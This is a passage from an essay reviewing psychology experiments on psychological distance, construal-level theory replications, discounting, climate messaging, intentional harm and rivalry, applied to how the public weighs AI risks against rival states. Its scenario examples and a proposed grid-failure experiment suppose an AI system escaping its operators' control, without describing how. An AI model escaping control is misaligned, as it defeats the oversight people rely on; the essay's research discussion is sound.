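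The replication team chose from 106 candidate experiments. They dropped those that had already failed a replication and those whose original results did not fit the theory, exclusions that if anything favoured the theory. On Liberman's advice, they also dropped experiments that relied on perceptual puzzles. Of the five other measures of abstract thinking they tried on a computer, only the Behavior Identification Form worked as intended. They settled on the 1998 experiment on time and the 2006 experiment on space, and obtained the original materials for both.

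No earlier experiment on social distance or likelihood met their criteria, so they adapted the same task. To vary social distance, they asked participants to imagine another person doing the activities. For example, a 24-year-old British woman might read about Hannah, who was 26 and had a similar education and shared several of her interests, or about Paul, who was 44 and had little in common with her. To vary likelihood, they asked participants to imagine helping a friend move house if the friend got a new job. The friend thought the chance of getting the job was either 95% or 5%.

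The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the four experiments and to its near or far version. A positive d in the table means people thought more abstractly about the far version, as the theory predicts. The last column adjusts for differences in how pleasant the descriptions sounded.

| Distance | Near version | Far version | Original d | Replication d (95% interval) | d allowing for pleasantness |
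|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Tomorrow | Next year | 0.92 | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) | 0.12 |
| Space | Home near one's own city | Home near a distant city in the same country | 0.55 | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) | 0.03 |
| Social | Someone similar | Someone dissimilar | No direct original | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.19) | 0.006 |
| Likelihood | 95% chance | 5% chance | No direct original | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) | 0.03 |

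Only distance in time had an effect in the predicted direction that was distinguishable from zero, and it was about an eleventh of the 1998 estimate. People who imagined next year chose an average of 9.41 abstract descriptions out of 19, compared with 9.09 for people who imagined tomorrow. Under the new estimate, a random person from the "next year" group would think more abstractly than a random person from the "tomorrow" group about 52% of the time, compared with about 74% under the 1998 estimate and 50% if there were no effect.

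An experiment would need about 4,900 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small, but the typical earlier experiment had 70. Calderon and colleagues calculated that experiments of that size would have detected it about 5% of the time, which is roughly how often they would produce a false positive if there were no effect.

The social-distance result was the opposite of what was predicted. The organisers had separate groups of people rate the descriptions, and these groups found the abstract ones clearly more positive. "Securing the house", for example, sounds more admirable than "putting a key in the lock". Participants preferred flattering descriptions for people like themselves, and these happened to be the abstract ones. Once the analysis allowed for this, the effect vanished. The largest effect in the project therefore came from favouritism towards similar people,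 not from distance changing how abstractly participants thought. This resembles in-group bias, although Paul was a stranger rather than a rival.

### Other failed replications

The result was not a complete surprise, because Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2020) had already failed twice to repeat a well-known finding that people think more abstractly about unlikely events. Their studies had 115 and 120 participants, compared with 20 and 34 in the originals.

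*Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), presented at a psychology conference in Budapest, was a broader check. It repeated 20 randomly selected published studies, each with 2.5 times as many participants as the original, for a total of 6,513. Nineteen failed to replicate. The average effect was a correlation below 0.10, equivalent to a d of roughly 0.2 or less. Random selection addresses the suspicion that the replicators had picked weak studies. The audit's results are more compatible with a modest effect than those of the 78-laboratory project.

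In a 2024 preprint that Calderon and colleagues describe, Maier and colleagues reanalyzed the data that Soderberg's team had pooled. They used a newer correction for publication bias, which averages over several statistical models instead of relying on one. The corrected effect of distance on abstract thinking was close to zero. They also found far more positive results in the published research than studies of that size should have produced.

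Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, a post on a blog about the credibility of psychological research, warns against reading too much into estimates made this way. The method starts from assumptions that pull the estimate towards zero, then pulls it further by giving some weight to a model in which there is no effect at all. A true but modest effect can therefore look like no effect. This warning comes from a critic of the theory. An earlier post on the blog, *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit* (2022), argued that false positives were so likely in this research that readers should require a significance level of 0.001 instead of the usual 0.05. The 2026 replication is better evidence than the reanalysis because its organisers collected new data and reported all of it, so they did not have to guess at missing studies.

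### The critics' reply

Defenders of the theory responded in the same journal with *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, arguing that the replication fell short of normal research standards. They say that many participants were inattentive, some were not native speakers of the language they were tested in, and some translations lost the intended meaning. They also call the manipulations of distance confusing, weak or mixed up with pleasantness. Their reanalysis of some of the data and their new study both found an effect of time.

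Inattention can explain only a little of the gap. About 17% of participants could not correctly recall the scenario they had been asked to imagine. If people who ignore the instructions answer the same way in both versions, they shrink the effect roughly in proportion to their number, so about nine in ten participants would have had to do this to shrink it from 0.92 to 0.08. When Calderon and colleagues excluded everyone who failed the question about the scenario, the effect of time stayed at 0.08, though its confidence interval now just included zero.

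Poor translations should have made the results vary by language, but the organisers found no sign of such variation. Results differed between laboratories no more than expected by chance. This also makes it hard to argue that the effect is strong in some countries and absent in others, although no African or South American laboratory took part.

The complaint that the manipulations were weak is partly fair. The organisers checked whether the far versions felt more distant than the near ones and found large differences, from a d of 0.98 for time to 1.98 for likelihood. But to keep the task from influencing the answers, they asked people who had taken part in one of the other three experiments. The check therefore shows that "next year" feels farther away than "tomorrow" when someone asks, but not that participants felt the distance while answering 19 questions about housework. Still, the wording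 for time closely followed the original, and laboratories with bigger differences on the check did not find bigger effects.

The data support the critics most on pleasantness. When Calderon and colleagues adjusted for it, the effect of time rose to 0.12, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.19. Together with the critics' own positive study, this makes it likely that imagining a later date makes people think slightly more abstractly. But 0.12 is about an eighth of the original effect, and the same adjustment did not raise the effects of space or likelihood.

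Other researchers are trying to build more sensitive tests. *A case study for optimizing research paradigms* describes an experiment in which the same people respond to both near and far events, so that differences between people no longer blur the comparison. In a commentary, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, researchers object to judging the theory a success or failure from one project and would rather see it revised as evidence accumulates. That is reasonable, but a revision would have to state when distance matters. It would also have to explain why the link has been so hard to find, since the theory's supporters have presented it as a basic feature of human thought.

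### What the replication did not test

The questionnaire measures only one aspect of abstraction, whether people think about why they do something or how they do it. The theory also covers other aspects, such as sorting things into broad categories, and distance might affect those more. The replication also used only mundane activities, and nobody imagined an attack, a flood or an AI system that had escaped its operators. A defender of the theory could still propose that distance changes how people think about danger in particular.

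The replication also did not measure whether anyone cared, worried or acted. Many experiments on construal-level theory do measure "downstream consequences", the effects that abstract thinking is supposed to have on judgments and behaviour. In one, Todorov, Goren and Trope offered people promotional campaigns that were either likely or unlikely to take place. When the campaigns were unlikely, people cared more about how attractive an offer was and less about how convenient it was. According to the theory, they saw the unlikely campaigns more abstractly and so gave more weight to the main point than to the practical details. Soderberg and colleagues found a medium-sized average effect in studies of this kind too.

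These results now need a different explanation. Calderon and colleagues question how distance could have large effects on behaviour through abstract thinking if it barely changes abstract thinking. Distance might affect behaviour by another route, or the behavioural effects might also be exaggerated. Several of these effects have already failed to replicate. In *An Investigation of Abstract Construal on Impression Formation*, McCarthy (2018) worked with several laboratories to retest his earlier finding that distance from a person changes the impression people form of them, and they did not find the effect again.

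Abstract language may still weaken people's reaction to a danger. In a preliminary study for the 2026 project, people were asked directly to think in abstract or concrete terms, and the instructions had a large effect on their questionnaire scores (d = 1.42). So people can easily be led to think abstractly, but distance is a poor way to do it.

None of this is evidence against discounting, which depends only on an outcome's size and date. Someone could picture a flood in 2060 and a flood next week in equally vivid detail and still give less weight to the later one. Evidence against discounting would have to come from choices between earlier and later outcomes.

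### Discounting money, the environment and health

In *Discounting Future Green*, Hardisty and Weber (2009) tested whether people are more impatient about the environment than about money. They might be, because clean air belongs to everyone and nobody can put it in a bank. In three studies, participants chose between hypothetical gains or losses that would come either immediately or after one or ten years. The choices concerned money, the environment or the participant's health.

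People discounted environmental outcomes about as much as financial ones. Whether the outcome was good or bad made more difference. As in earlier research, people discounted gains more than losses, and this held for money, the environment and health. The gap was widest for health, where people discounted gains more, and losses less, than in the other two areas.

This is evidence against a special blind spot for environmental harm. It also makes neglect of AI risk harder to explain by impatience alone, because a disaster that injures or kills people is a loss of health, the kind of outcome people discounted least. The comparison is loose, however, because Hardisty and Weber's participants knew what would happen and when, whereas nobody knows whether or when loss of control over AI would happen. Findings about a ten-year delay also provide little evidence about how people weigh harm to those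 not yet born.

Patience with money is also a poor guide to patience with other things. Frederick and colleagues reviewed studies by Gretchen Chapman and her co-authors, who found only weak correlations between how much people discounted money and how much they discounted health. Someone who saves carefully for retirement may still put off seeing a doctor. To estimate how people discount dangers from AI, researchers would have to ask about those dangers, rather than about choices between $100 now and $110 next month.

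### Bringing climate change closer

Climate campaigners have long tried to make the danger seem nearer by showing local floods instead of polar bears and talking about this decade instead of the end of the century. Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023) reviewed the research behind this approach in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* and found little support for it.

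Most people already think climate change is happening now and close to them, according to the opinion polls in the review, so messages to that effect give them no new information. People who see climate change as more distant do not always do less about it, perhaps because people can care a great deal about those in other countries or later generations. Researchers who have tried to make climate change seem closer have not reliably increased action.

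Polls about climate change can't show how distant people think loss of control of AI is, and the climate research gives a reason to check this before trying to make the danger seem nearer. If many people do see it as remote, there is room to change that, but the climate research suggests that doing so might have little effect.

In *"Proximising" climate change reconsidered*, Brügger, Morton and Dessai report two experiments on fear and scepticism and argue that even construal-level theory does not straightforwardly predict that nearness leads to action. On their view, bringing the danger closer gives fear more influence over a decision, and scepticism less, without making the decision more favourable. Nearness might move a frightened person to act, but it would have little effect on someone who feels no fear.

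The experiments do not establish that fear itself has more influence when a danger is close. The expected pattern appeared when the researchers measured how afraid participants said they felt, but not when they used an experimental procedure to make some participants more afraid than others. People who say they are afraid differ from calmer people in many other ways, such as how much they know about the climate or how they vote, and any of these differences could have produced the pattern.

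### The climate tournaments

Most of these studies tested one message at a time, with different participants and measures of success, so their results are hard to compare. An intervention tournament avoids this by randomly assigning people to one of many messages or to a control group, then measuring the same outcomes in everyone.

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu et al., 2024) reports the largest of these experiments, with 59,440 participants in 63 countries. The researchers tested 11 approaches suggested by experts, one of which was meant to reduce psychological distance. For that one, they told participants about recent natural disasters in their own country that climate change had contributed to, and asked them to write about the effects of climate change on their community. For another, they asked participants to write a letter to a member of a future generation.

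The effects depended heavily on the outcome:

- Reducing distance did the most for belief in climate change, which it raised by 2.3%.
- The letter did the most for support for climate policies, which it raised by 2.6%.
- Willingness to share information rose most, by 12.1%, after a message designed to provoke negative emotions.
- Nothing increased the number of trees that people earned through a tedious task, and several approaches reduced it.

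When researchers made climate change feel closer, people believed in it slightly more but didn't work harder to do anything about it. Tree planting may have dropped because participants had just spent several minutes reading and writing and were less willing to take on another chore, rather than because the messages put them off. Still, these results are a reason not to use belief, or even policy support, as a stand-in for action.

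It is also unclear whether distance caused the gain in belief. Local disasters are closer than melting ice caps, but they are also more vivid and easier to remember, so the availability heuristic would predict the same result. A cleaner test would describe one disaster in the same detail and change only its date or place.

Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Loh and Ren*, give further results from a later tournament that compared 17 approaches with a control group. Their original analysis had left out people who did not believe in climate change. Loh and Ren worried that the successful messages might backfire with these people, so Sinclair's team repeated the analysis with them included.

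The two approaches that had most raised people's intentions to act were again the letter to a future generation and a guided exercise in imagining the future, in a version about preventing harm to oneself. Both also raised intentions among people who called themselves very conservative, with estimated effects of 0.27 for the letter and 0.31 for the exercise. Among people who strongly doubted climate change, none of the 17 approaches had an effect distinguishable from zero, including the letter (−0.02) and the exercise (0.14). Vlasceanu and colleagues had also found that their messages worked mostly on non-sceptics. None of the messages clearly backfired, but the study included few strong sceptics, so it could have missed a modest backlash.

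All four versions of the imagination exercise asked people to think about the future, but two focused on the participant and two on somebody else. Among very conservative participants, both versions about oneself raised intentions (by 0.31 and 0.22), while the versions about others each had an estimated effect of 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero. If that difference is real, who would be affected mattered more than when. Messages about personal benefits (0.27) and moral values (0.25) did about as well with the same group, so raising intentions did not require thinking about the future.

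These comparisons call for caution because Sinclair and colleagues made them after the fact and compared each version with the control group, not with the other versions. They also found no significant evidence that the approaches worked differently for conservatives and liberals, or for believers and sceptics. They measured what people intended to do, which takes no effort to report, and in the 63-country tournament no message improved results on the one task that took real effort.

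## Experiments on intentional harm and on competing with a rival

Making a danger seem nearer does little to get people to act, so their reaction to rivals may depend on something other than closeness. Unlike a flood or a software fault, a hostile rival acts on purpose and gains when others lose, and researchers can test both differences. Psychologists have studied intent mostly with stories in which the damage stays the same but who caused it changes. Economists and biologists have studied competition with games played for small sums of money, and management researchers have used sports results.

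### Damage done on purpose

*Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* (Ames and Fiske, 2013) reports that people judged identical damage to be worse when somebody had meant to cause it. In the first experiment, 80 people read about a chief executive whose poor investment cost his employees part of their pay. Some read that he had done it deliberately, so that the employees would work harder for profits in future, while others read that he had made a mistake. Those who read the deliberate version rated the harm 39% higher on a scale from 0 to 100, according to Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*.

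That difference may not be an error. Employees whose boss cheated them may well suffer more than employees whose boss was incompetent, even if they lose the same amount of money. A second experiment avoided this problem by asking participants to estimate a total that had a correct answer. They read about a town with a water shortage, then saw a series of costs appear briefly on a screen, such as $80 for lost medical supplies and $600 for lost crops. The costs added up to $2,862. People who thought a man had diverted the river on purpose estimated $5,120 on average, while the comparison group estimated $2,753.

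*Intent to Harm*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that participants still overestimated the damage when the researchers paid them to be accurate. They also overestimated it when they could say separately how much the culprit should pay as punishment, so they were not simply using the damage estimate to express their anger.

The Association for Psychological Science describes a comparison group that blamed a drought, while Scientific American describes one that read that the man had diverted the river by accident. Both may be right, since there was more than one study of the water shortage. The difference matters because a drought removes the human cause as well as the intention, while an accident removes only the intention.

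The river experiment had 55 participants, according to Scientific American. With about 27 people in each group, an effect would need a d of roughly 0.54 or more to be statistically significant, so the true effect may be smaller. *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* reports that the effect was "fully mediated by blame motivation", meaning that the wish to blame somebody statistically accounted for all of it. But this analysis relies on a correlation between blame and the estimates, so it can't rule out that people blamed the man more because they thought he had done more damage.

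Later research on other subjects points the same way. In *The Aversive Racism Theory of Cultural Appropriation*, about 330 Black and White participants judged how much harm an act of cultural appropriation had done. The average rating was 4.49 when the person responsible had bad intentions, 2.99 when participants read nothing about intentions, and 2.32 when the intentions were good. The difference between the first two ratings is moderately large (d of about 0.76). But disrespect is a large part of the harm in such cases, so bad intentions may have increased the actual harm.

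Royzman and Baron found in 2002 that people judge an action less harshly when the harm is a by-product than when the action causes it directly. *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm* reports two preregistered replications, with 46 students in Hong Kong and 314 Americans online. Both found the effect, with a d of 0.46 or 0.47, compared with about 0.70 in the original. This suggests that people would judge a state more leniently if it endangered others only as a side effect of racing to lead in AI. But the participants judged how moral the actions were, not how much damage they did. Neither project repeated the river experiment, so the evidence that intention makes harm seem worse is stronger than the evidence for how much worse it seems.

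Ames and Fiske think the bias could lead governments to spend too much on preventing terrorism and murder and too little on global warming or malnutrition. Their experiments don't test this, because participants estimated past damage rather than dividing a budget. A government might also have good reasons to spend more on stopping an attacker than on preventing an accident that does the same damage, because an attacker who succeeds may try again. But that would not justify misjudging the cost of the first attack by more than $2,000.

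### Damage that people cause by accident

People react more strongly to harm caused by people than to harm from natural causes, even when nobody intends it. In four experiments, Siegrist and Sütterlin (2014), in *Human and Nature‐Caused Hazards*, compared people's reactions to the same bad outcome with a human or a natural cause. In one pair of stories, which Siegrist (2018) later quoted in a lecture, a large amount of oil either leaked into the sea on an oil platform or seeped naturally through cracks in the sea floor. More than 1,200 birds died in both stories, but participants judged the outcome worse when people had caused it.

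Siegrist and Sütterlin explain this with the affect heuristic. People already feel worse about oil platforms than about natural seeps, and that feeling influences how they judge the birds' deaths. In the same experiments, participants rated nuclear power more negatively than solar power after reading identical information about the risks. This supports the explanation, because neither technology involved an attacker. Still, a leak on a platform suggests that somebody was careless and could prevent the next one. Participants may have considered this even though the number of dead birds was the same.

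People may also prefer natural misfortunes to artificial ones. In a survey of 185 people, mostly American undergraduates, participants chose between ten pairs of equally severe misfortunes, such as a rash from poison ivy or from formaldehyde. About half had a statistically significant preference for the natural versions, and none had one for the artificial versions. Participants found lightning scarier than a downed power line but still preferred to be burned by lightning, so fear alone can't explain that choice.

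These findings give no reason to expect people to fear one of the two AI risks more than the other. Loss of control of AI would be a human-caused disaster, like the leak on the platform, and so would harm from a rival's AI. If people react mainly to human causes, they should find both worse than a natural disaster of the same size. They would fear the foreign state more only if they also reacted to intention or rivalry.

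According to Vanderbilt Law School, a nationally representative survey published in 2009 by the economist W. Kip Viscusi found that Americans valued preventing a death from terrorism almost twice as highly as preventing one from a natural disaster. Respondents chose between policies that would prevent different numbers of deaths, with traffic deaths as the common point of comparison. The result held after Viscusi accounted for how likely respondents thought each danger was to affect them.

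This is better evidence about public priorities than an estimate of lost crops, because respondents had to trade lives saved from one danger against lives saved from another. But intent was not the only difference between terrorism and natural disasters. Viscusi thinks people were less generous towards disaster victims partly because they suspected some of them of choosing to live in risky places and counting on insurance or aid. Respondents also valued preventing a traffic death about as highly as preventing a terrorism death, although very few drivers intend to kill. If hostile intent mattered most, they should have put terrorism well ahead of traffic too.

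### Enemies and the feeling of control

In an experiment on the 2008 US presidential election, Sullivan and colleagues found that people were more suspicious of the candidate they opposed when they felt less in control. The experiment shows how worry about an impersonal hazard could make people suspicious of a rival. It doesn't show that they worry more about the rival than about the hazard, because participants didn't compare the two. In *Could two negative emotions be a positive?*, Motro and Sullivan argue that an enemy's effect on people's sense of control depends on whether the threat makes them anxious and whether they are angry at the enemy. Sullivan worked on both projects, so the second is not an independent check on the first. The weak results from other experiments on loss of control and conspiracy beliefs are another reason for caution.

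### Rivals and effort

Kilduff, Elfenbein and Staw (2010), in *The Psychology of Rivalry*, studied American college basketball to find out what makes an opponent a rival. They asked student sportswriters how strong a rivalry their university's team had with each of its opponents. Much of the variation in their ratings depended on the particular pair of teams, not just on how good or famous each team was. Rivalries were stronger between teams that were near each other, were similar in status and had often played each other in evenly matched games.

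By this standard, two AI companies in San Francisco are more natural rivals than the United States and China, which are far apart and have very different political systems. A close contest to build the best AI systems could still create a rivalry between the two countries, and leaders and journalists can remind people of earlier disputes. But if the basketball findings apply to states, being foreign and powerful is not enough to make a country a strong rival.

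*Driven to Win* (Kilduff, 2014) then looked at effort. In one study, people who recalled competing against a personal rival reported more motivation than people who recalled another competitor. The other study used six years of results from a running club. Kilduff inferred rivalries from the records rather than asking the runners, counting two runners as rivals if they were similar, raced each other often and tended to finish close together. Runners were about five seconds per kilometre faster when a rival was in the race. Over five kilometres that is 25 seconds, or a little under 2% for someone who usually takes 25 minutes.

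Kilduff measured real effort rather than stated intentions. But nobody assigned the rivals at random, and runners may have entered the same races as their rivals when they were fit or the course was fast. Kilduff took several such explanations into account, though an analysis of past results can never exclude them all. The runners were also racing with the rival in sight, so it is uncertain how far the finding applies to a voter or an engineer who reads about competition on the other side of the world.

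### How a rival changes the payoff

Experiments with money can measure effort more precisely. Economists often use a public goods game, in which each member of a group can keep some money or put it into a shared fund. The fund grows and everyone gets an equal share, so the group does best if all contribute, but each member does better by keeping their own money.

Puurtinen and Mappes (2008), in *Between-group competition and human cooperation*, had 192 Finnish students play such a game in groups of four, with and without a rival group. Each player started a round with 20 units of money. The experimenters doubled whatever went into the fund and divided it equally, so a player who gave one unit got back half a unit:

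change in own earnings per unit given = −1 + 2/4 = −0.5

In the competitive version, they then paired groups at random and compared their total earnings. The group that had earned less had to pay the other group twice the difference. Each extra unit in the fund raised a group's total earnings by one, so it brought in two more units from the other group, or half a unit for each member:

change in own earnings per unit given = −1 + 2/4 + 2/4 = 0

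Suppose your three teammates and all four members of the rival group each give 10 units. The table shows what happens if you give nothing, 10 or 20.

| Your contribution | Your earnings without a rival | Your earnings with a rival | Each teammate's earnings with a rival | Each rival's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 30 | 20 | 35 |
| 10 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 20 | 25 | 30 | 40 | 25 |

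Without a rival, giving 20 units instead of nothing costs you 10. With a rival, it costs you nothing, doubles each teammate's earnings and takes 10 units from each rival. If the losers had to pay three times the difference, you would gain a quarter of a unit for every unit you gave, so a selfish player would contribute everything.

Competing with a rival raised players' average earnings over ten rounds from 251 units to 333. They would have earned 200 if nobody had contributed and 400 if everybody had contributed everything, so these averages imply that players gave about 13 of their 20 units each round with a rival and about 5 without. Contributions fell over the rounds without a rival but stayed nearly constant with one. Players with a rival also said they felt angrier at teammates who gave less than they did, by 14 points on a 100-point scale, and slightly guiltier when they themselves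 came out ahead.

The extra contributions do not show that people react specially to rivals. The prize removed the personal cost of giving, so players who wanted to help teammates, raise everyone's earnings, or beat the other group all had reason to give more. Because a selfish player had no reason to choose any particular amount, the experiment can't separate these motives.

*Between-group competition, intra-group cooperation and relative performance* describes several other games with different prizes, and competition also raised contributions in all of them. In one, by Reuben and Tyran, people contributed more even though every group could come first at the same time, so one group's success did not require another's failure. Eckel, Fatas and colleagues (2016), in *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game*, removed the lowest-earning groups from the game, and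 contributions became very high. Majolo and Maréchal (2017), in *Between-group competition elicits within-group cooperation in children*, found that children also cooperated more within their own group when it was competing with another.

### Separating the rival from the reward

If rivals matter only because beating them earns a reward, a reward without a rival should work just as well. Jillian Jordan and her colleagues tested this by offering some groups a reward for contributing more than another group, and others a reward for reaching a fixed target. The target raised contributions as much as the competition did, which suggests that a clear goal can produce much of the effect usually credited to an opponent. Majolo and Romero (2018) discuss the study in a commentary of the same title, *No unique effect of intergroup competition on cooperation*, as part of the debate over whether competition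 between groups led humans to cooperate.

Barclay and Benard (2020), in *The effects of social vs. asocial threats on group cooperation*, found the opposite when they kept the rewards and risks identical and changed only how they described the threat. In Guelph, Canada, 120 people played in 40 groups of three. Each group ran an imaginary company that could go bankrupt in any of 20 rounds, and everyone in a bankrupt company lost their earnings for that round and the one before. Half of the groups read that they could fail because rival businesses might outcompete them, and the other half read that they might run out of money in an uncertain economy. The rivals did not exist, and fewer than 6% of the words in the instructions and comprehension tests differed between the two versions.

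Players could reduce the danger by contributing. If a company had a 40% chance of failing and its owners together contributed 20 dollars in game currency, the chance fell to 30%. Groups that read about rivals contributed more, especially when the risk was low. Every contribution also grew by half before the group shared it out, so contributing more made these groups richer as well as safer.

This experiment comes closer than any other in this area to testing whether a rival matters when the danger stays the same size. But each condition had only 20 groups, and members of a group influenced one another, so the effective sample was smaller than 120 people. The wording could also explain the result, because "to compete effectively" may urge people to try harder than "to continue operating effectively" does, even if they feel no more threatened. Another version of the experiment could describe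 both dangers in equally urgent language.

Barclay and Benard also let players pay to make the danger look larger or smaller to the rest of their group. Players exaggerated threats from rivals and from the economy by similar amounts, but the richest player in each group, who had the most to lose from competition inside it, exaggerated rival threats more than the poorer players did. This is some evidence that people in powerful positions find rivals useful, though being the richest player in a three-person game is very different from leading a government.

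Weisel and Zultan found that people cooperated more when another group could hurt theirs, but not when they had a chance to hurt the other group. This makes simple hostility a less likely explanation and suggests that people care about protecting their own side. The finding may not hold for contests that people see as a chance to win rather than a danger.

### What people give up to stay ahead

A person who tries harder because of a rival may want a better result for their own side or a bigger lead over the rival. Henri Tajfel and his colleagues separated these aims in *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (1971). In one experiment, 48 schoolboys from Bristol said which paintings they preferred, without knowing whether Klee or Kandinsky had painted them. The researchers then assigned the boys to two groups at random, but told each boy that his group was the one that preferred Klee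 or the one that preferred Kandinsky. The boys divided points, worth a small amount of money, between anonymous members of the two groups, but could not give any to themselves.

On one sheet the boys could choose among 13 pairs of payments. At one end, a member of their own group got 7 points and a member of the other group got 1. At the opposite end, their own member got 19 and the other got 25. Each step towards that end gave their own member one more point and the other member two more, so the middle pair gave each member 13. The boys' choices leaned towards the first end, where their own member got more than the other, although this gave their own member up to 12 points fewer than they could have had. Many boys also tried to be fair.

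Grieco's formula for relative gains shows how much a boy had to care about the gap between the two sides to choose 7 and 1 over 19 and 25. If k is the weight he puts on the gap, the first pair is worth 7 + 6k to him and the second is worth 19 − 6k. The two are equal when k is 1, so he should choose 7 and 1 only if he cares at least as much about the gap as about his own side's points. The formula never gives him a reason to prefer a pair in between, so boys who chose one must also have been thinking about something else, such as fairness.

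This favouritism disappeared in a 1993 experiment in which David Karp and his colleagues paid participants a fixed amount, so that nobody could expect members of their own group to return a favour. When Amélie Mummendey and her colleagues had people divide something unpleasant instead of money, participants also mostly stopped favouring their own group. A disaster likewise gives people losses to share out, so Tajfel's result is weak evidence that people would accept a larger disaster so long as a rival suffered more.

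Adults can also give up gains to stay ahead of another country. In *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, Mutz and Kim (2017) gave a representative sample of Americans versions of a trade policy that differed in whether the United States and its trading partner would gain or lose. People cared more about what happened to Americans, and some preferred a policy that helped the United States and hurt the other country to one that helped both. These were mainly people who saw trade as a competition between nations.

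They did not have to give up any American gains to get this result, so they showed less commitment to winning than the boys who gave their own side fewer points. The preference also depended on how people saw trade. Americans who thought both countries could benefit from it had less reason to want the other to lose. If the same is true of AI, describing it as a race may help make people care about relative gains, and that concern may then seem necessary because they believe they are in a race.

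People also break more rules against rivals. In *Whatever It Takes to Win*, Kilduff, Galinsky and colleagues (2016) found that Italian football players got more yellow and red cards in matches between rival teams. In their laboratory experiments, thinking about or facing a rival made people more willing to behave unethically. Referees may watch rival matches more closely, which could explain some of the cards but not the laboratory results.

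*Going for It on Fourth Down* (To, Kilduff and colleagues, 2018) found that American football teams gambled more often on risky plays when they faced a rival, and that people competing with a rival in the laboratory also took more risks. Such a gamble can be sensible in football, where a failed play loses only field position, but the same tendency would be much more worrying if it led a company to skip a safety test because a competitor was about to release a product.

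Extra effort against a rival can do good or harm, depending on what the effort produces. Puurtinen and Mappes doubled every contribution, which made everyone richer on average whoever won. If contributed money had instead vanished, like money spent on missiles, leaving only the winner's prize, two groups that each gave everything would have tied and ended up with nothing. Puurtinen and Mappes similarly note that a war without a clear winner destroys wealth on both sides.

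### When rivals face a common danger

Sherif's summer camp experiment is the best-known evidence that a shared problem can make rivals cooperate. He and his colleagues brought 22 boys aged about 11 to Robbers Cave State Park and kept them in two groups, the Rattlers and the Eagles. During a tournament with medals and knives as prizes, the groups burned each other's flags and raided each other's cabins. Sharing meals and films did not help, and some of the meals ended in food fights. The staff then arranged problems that affected both groups, including a failed water supply and a truck that would not start.

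After several such problems, the researchers asked the boys to name their friends. About 36% of the Rattlers' choices and 23% of the Eagles' were in the other group, up from less than 10% for both groups before. That is a large change, but the study had no comparison group that spent the same number of days at camp without these problems, so some of the hostility might have faded anyway.

The psychologist Gina Perry raised more serious doubts in *The Lost Boys* (2018). She described an earlier camp, in 1953, where the boys resisted the staff's attempts to set them against each other and Sherif abandoned the experiment. She also argued that the adults at Robbers Cave encouraged the conflict more than the published account suggested. Michael Billig had earlier pointed out that the staff were in effect a third group, with power over the other two. If these critics are right, the experiment is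 poor evidence that competition alone makes groups hostile, because adults arranged both the fight and the reconciliation.

The shared danger was also immediate, unlike a long-run risk. The boys were thirsty, and they found and cleared the blocked tap on the water tank the same day. The staff had suggested that vandals might have damaged the water supply, which gave the boys a possible culprit. In an earlier camp, Sherif had united two hostile groups by having them play softball against a team from outside. He did not consider this a good solution, because it replaced a small conflict with a larger one.

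Experiments on climate change come closer to testing a shared danger without an enemy. In *Drawing Attention to Global Climate Change Decreases Support for War*, Pyszczynski and colleagues (2012) reminded people that they will die, which often makes people more hostile to outsiders. Participants who then imagined a global climate disaster supported war less than those who imagined a local disaster. A danger that threatens everyone may make people feel that they belong to one large group. But the researchers measured attitudes shortly after the exercise, and supporting peace in a questionnaire required no sacrifice.

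In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski and colleagues (2008) gave each member of a six-person group €40 in real money. If the group failed to put €120 into a climate fund over ten rounds, there was a known chance that everyone would lose whatever they had kept. Five of ten groups reached the target when the chance was 90%, one of ten at 50%, and none at 10%. At 90%, the groups that failed would have been better off reaching the target. A member who contributed a fair share of €20 to a successful group kept the other €20, while a player who gave nothing to a failing group could expect to keep only €4 on average.

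People in that game had no rival and an obvious common interest, yet half of the groups still failed to prevent a near-certain loss. In *Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game*, Jacquet and colleagues (2013) varied when groups would receive the reward for success. Most groups reached the target when the reward would come the next day, and fewer did when it would come seven weeks later. No group succeeded when the reward was tree planting that would mainly benefit later generations. That last version changed who would benefit as well as when, so delay can't explain all of the failure.

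### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares a threat from a rival with a later danger of the same size. Barclay and Benard compared a rival with a bad economy, but both dangers threatened the players within minutes. Viscusi's respondents compared deaths from terrorism with deaths from natural disasters, without a long delay for either. Jacquet and colleagues varied the delay but did not include a rival.

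One way to fill the gap would be an experiment in which everyone reads about a ten-day failure of the national power grid. All versions would give the same probability, such as 10%, and the same number of deaths and financial loss. Researchers would then randomly assign one of four causes:

| Cause of the failure | Somebody intends the harm | A rival gains |
|---|---|---|
| A rival state sabotages the grid and its companies take the lost business | Yes | Yes |
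| A lone saboteur attacks the grid and no competitor profits | Yes | No |
| An AI system escapes its operators' control and a rival state's companies take the lost business | No | Yes |
| An AI system escapes its operators' control and no competitor profits | No | No |

For each cause, half of the participants would read that the danger was a year away, and half that it was thirty years away. Everyone would then divide a real $10 payment between themselves and the same organisation, which would work to protect the grid against all the causes. The remedy as well as the damage would therefore be the same for each cause. The researchers would also have to check whether participants thought the AI system intended the harm, since some might.

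If intention matters most, people should give more in the two sabotage versions. If they care about relative gains, they should also give more when a rival profits from an accident. If they discount future harm, they should give less to prevent the failure in thirty years, whatever its cause. According to the popular claim about rivals, people will give more to prevent sabotage by a rival next year than to prevent an equally damaging AI failure in thirty years. That difference alone could come from the rival, the intention or the date, so the other versions are needed to show which of them mattered.

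With about 800 participants, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.2 from any one of these three factors. The researchers would need about 3,100 to test whether a rival makes people less sensitive to delay, if the effect of delay differed by d = 0.2 between versions with and without a rival. That is many more than took part in most of the experiments on rivals, but far fewer than in the tests of construal-level theory or climate messages.

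## How people responded to real attacks, rivals and slow hazards

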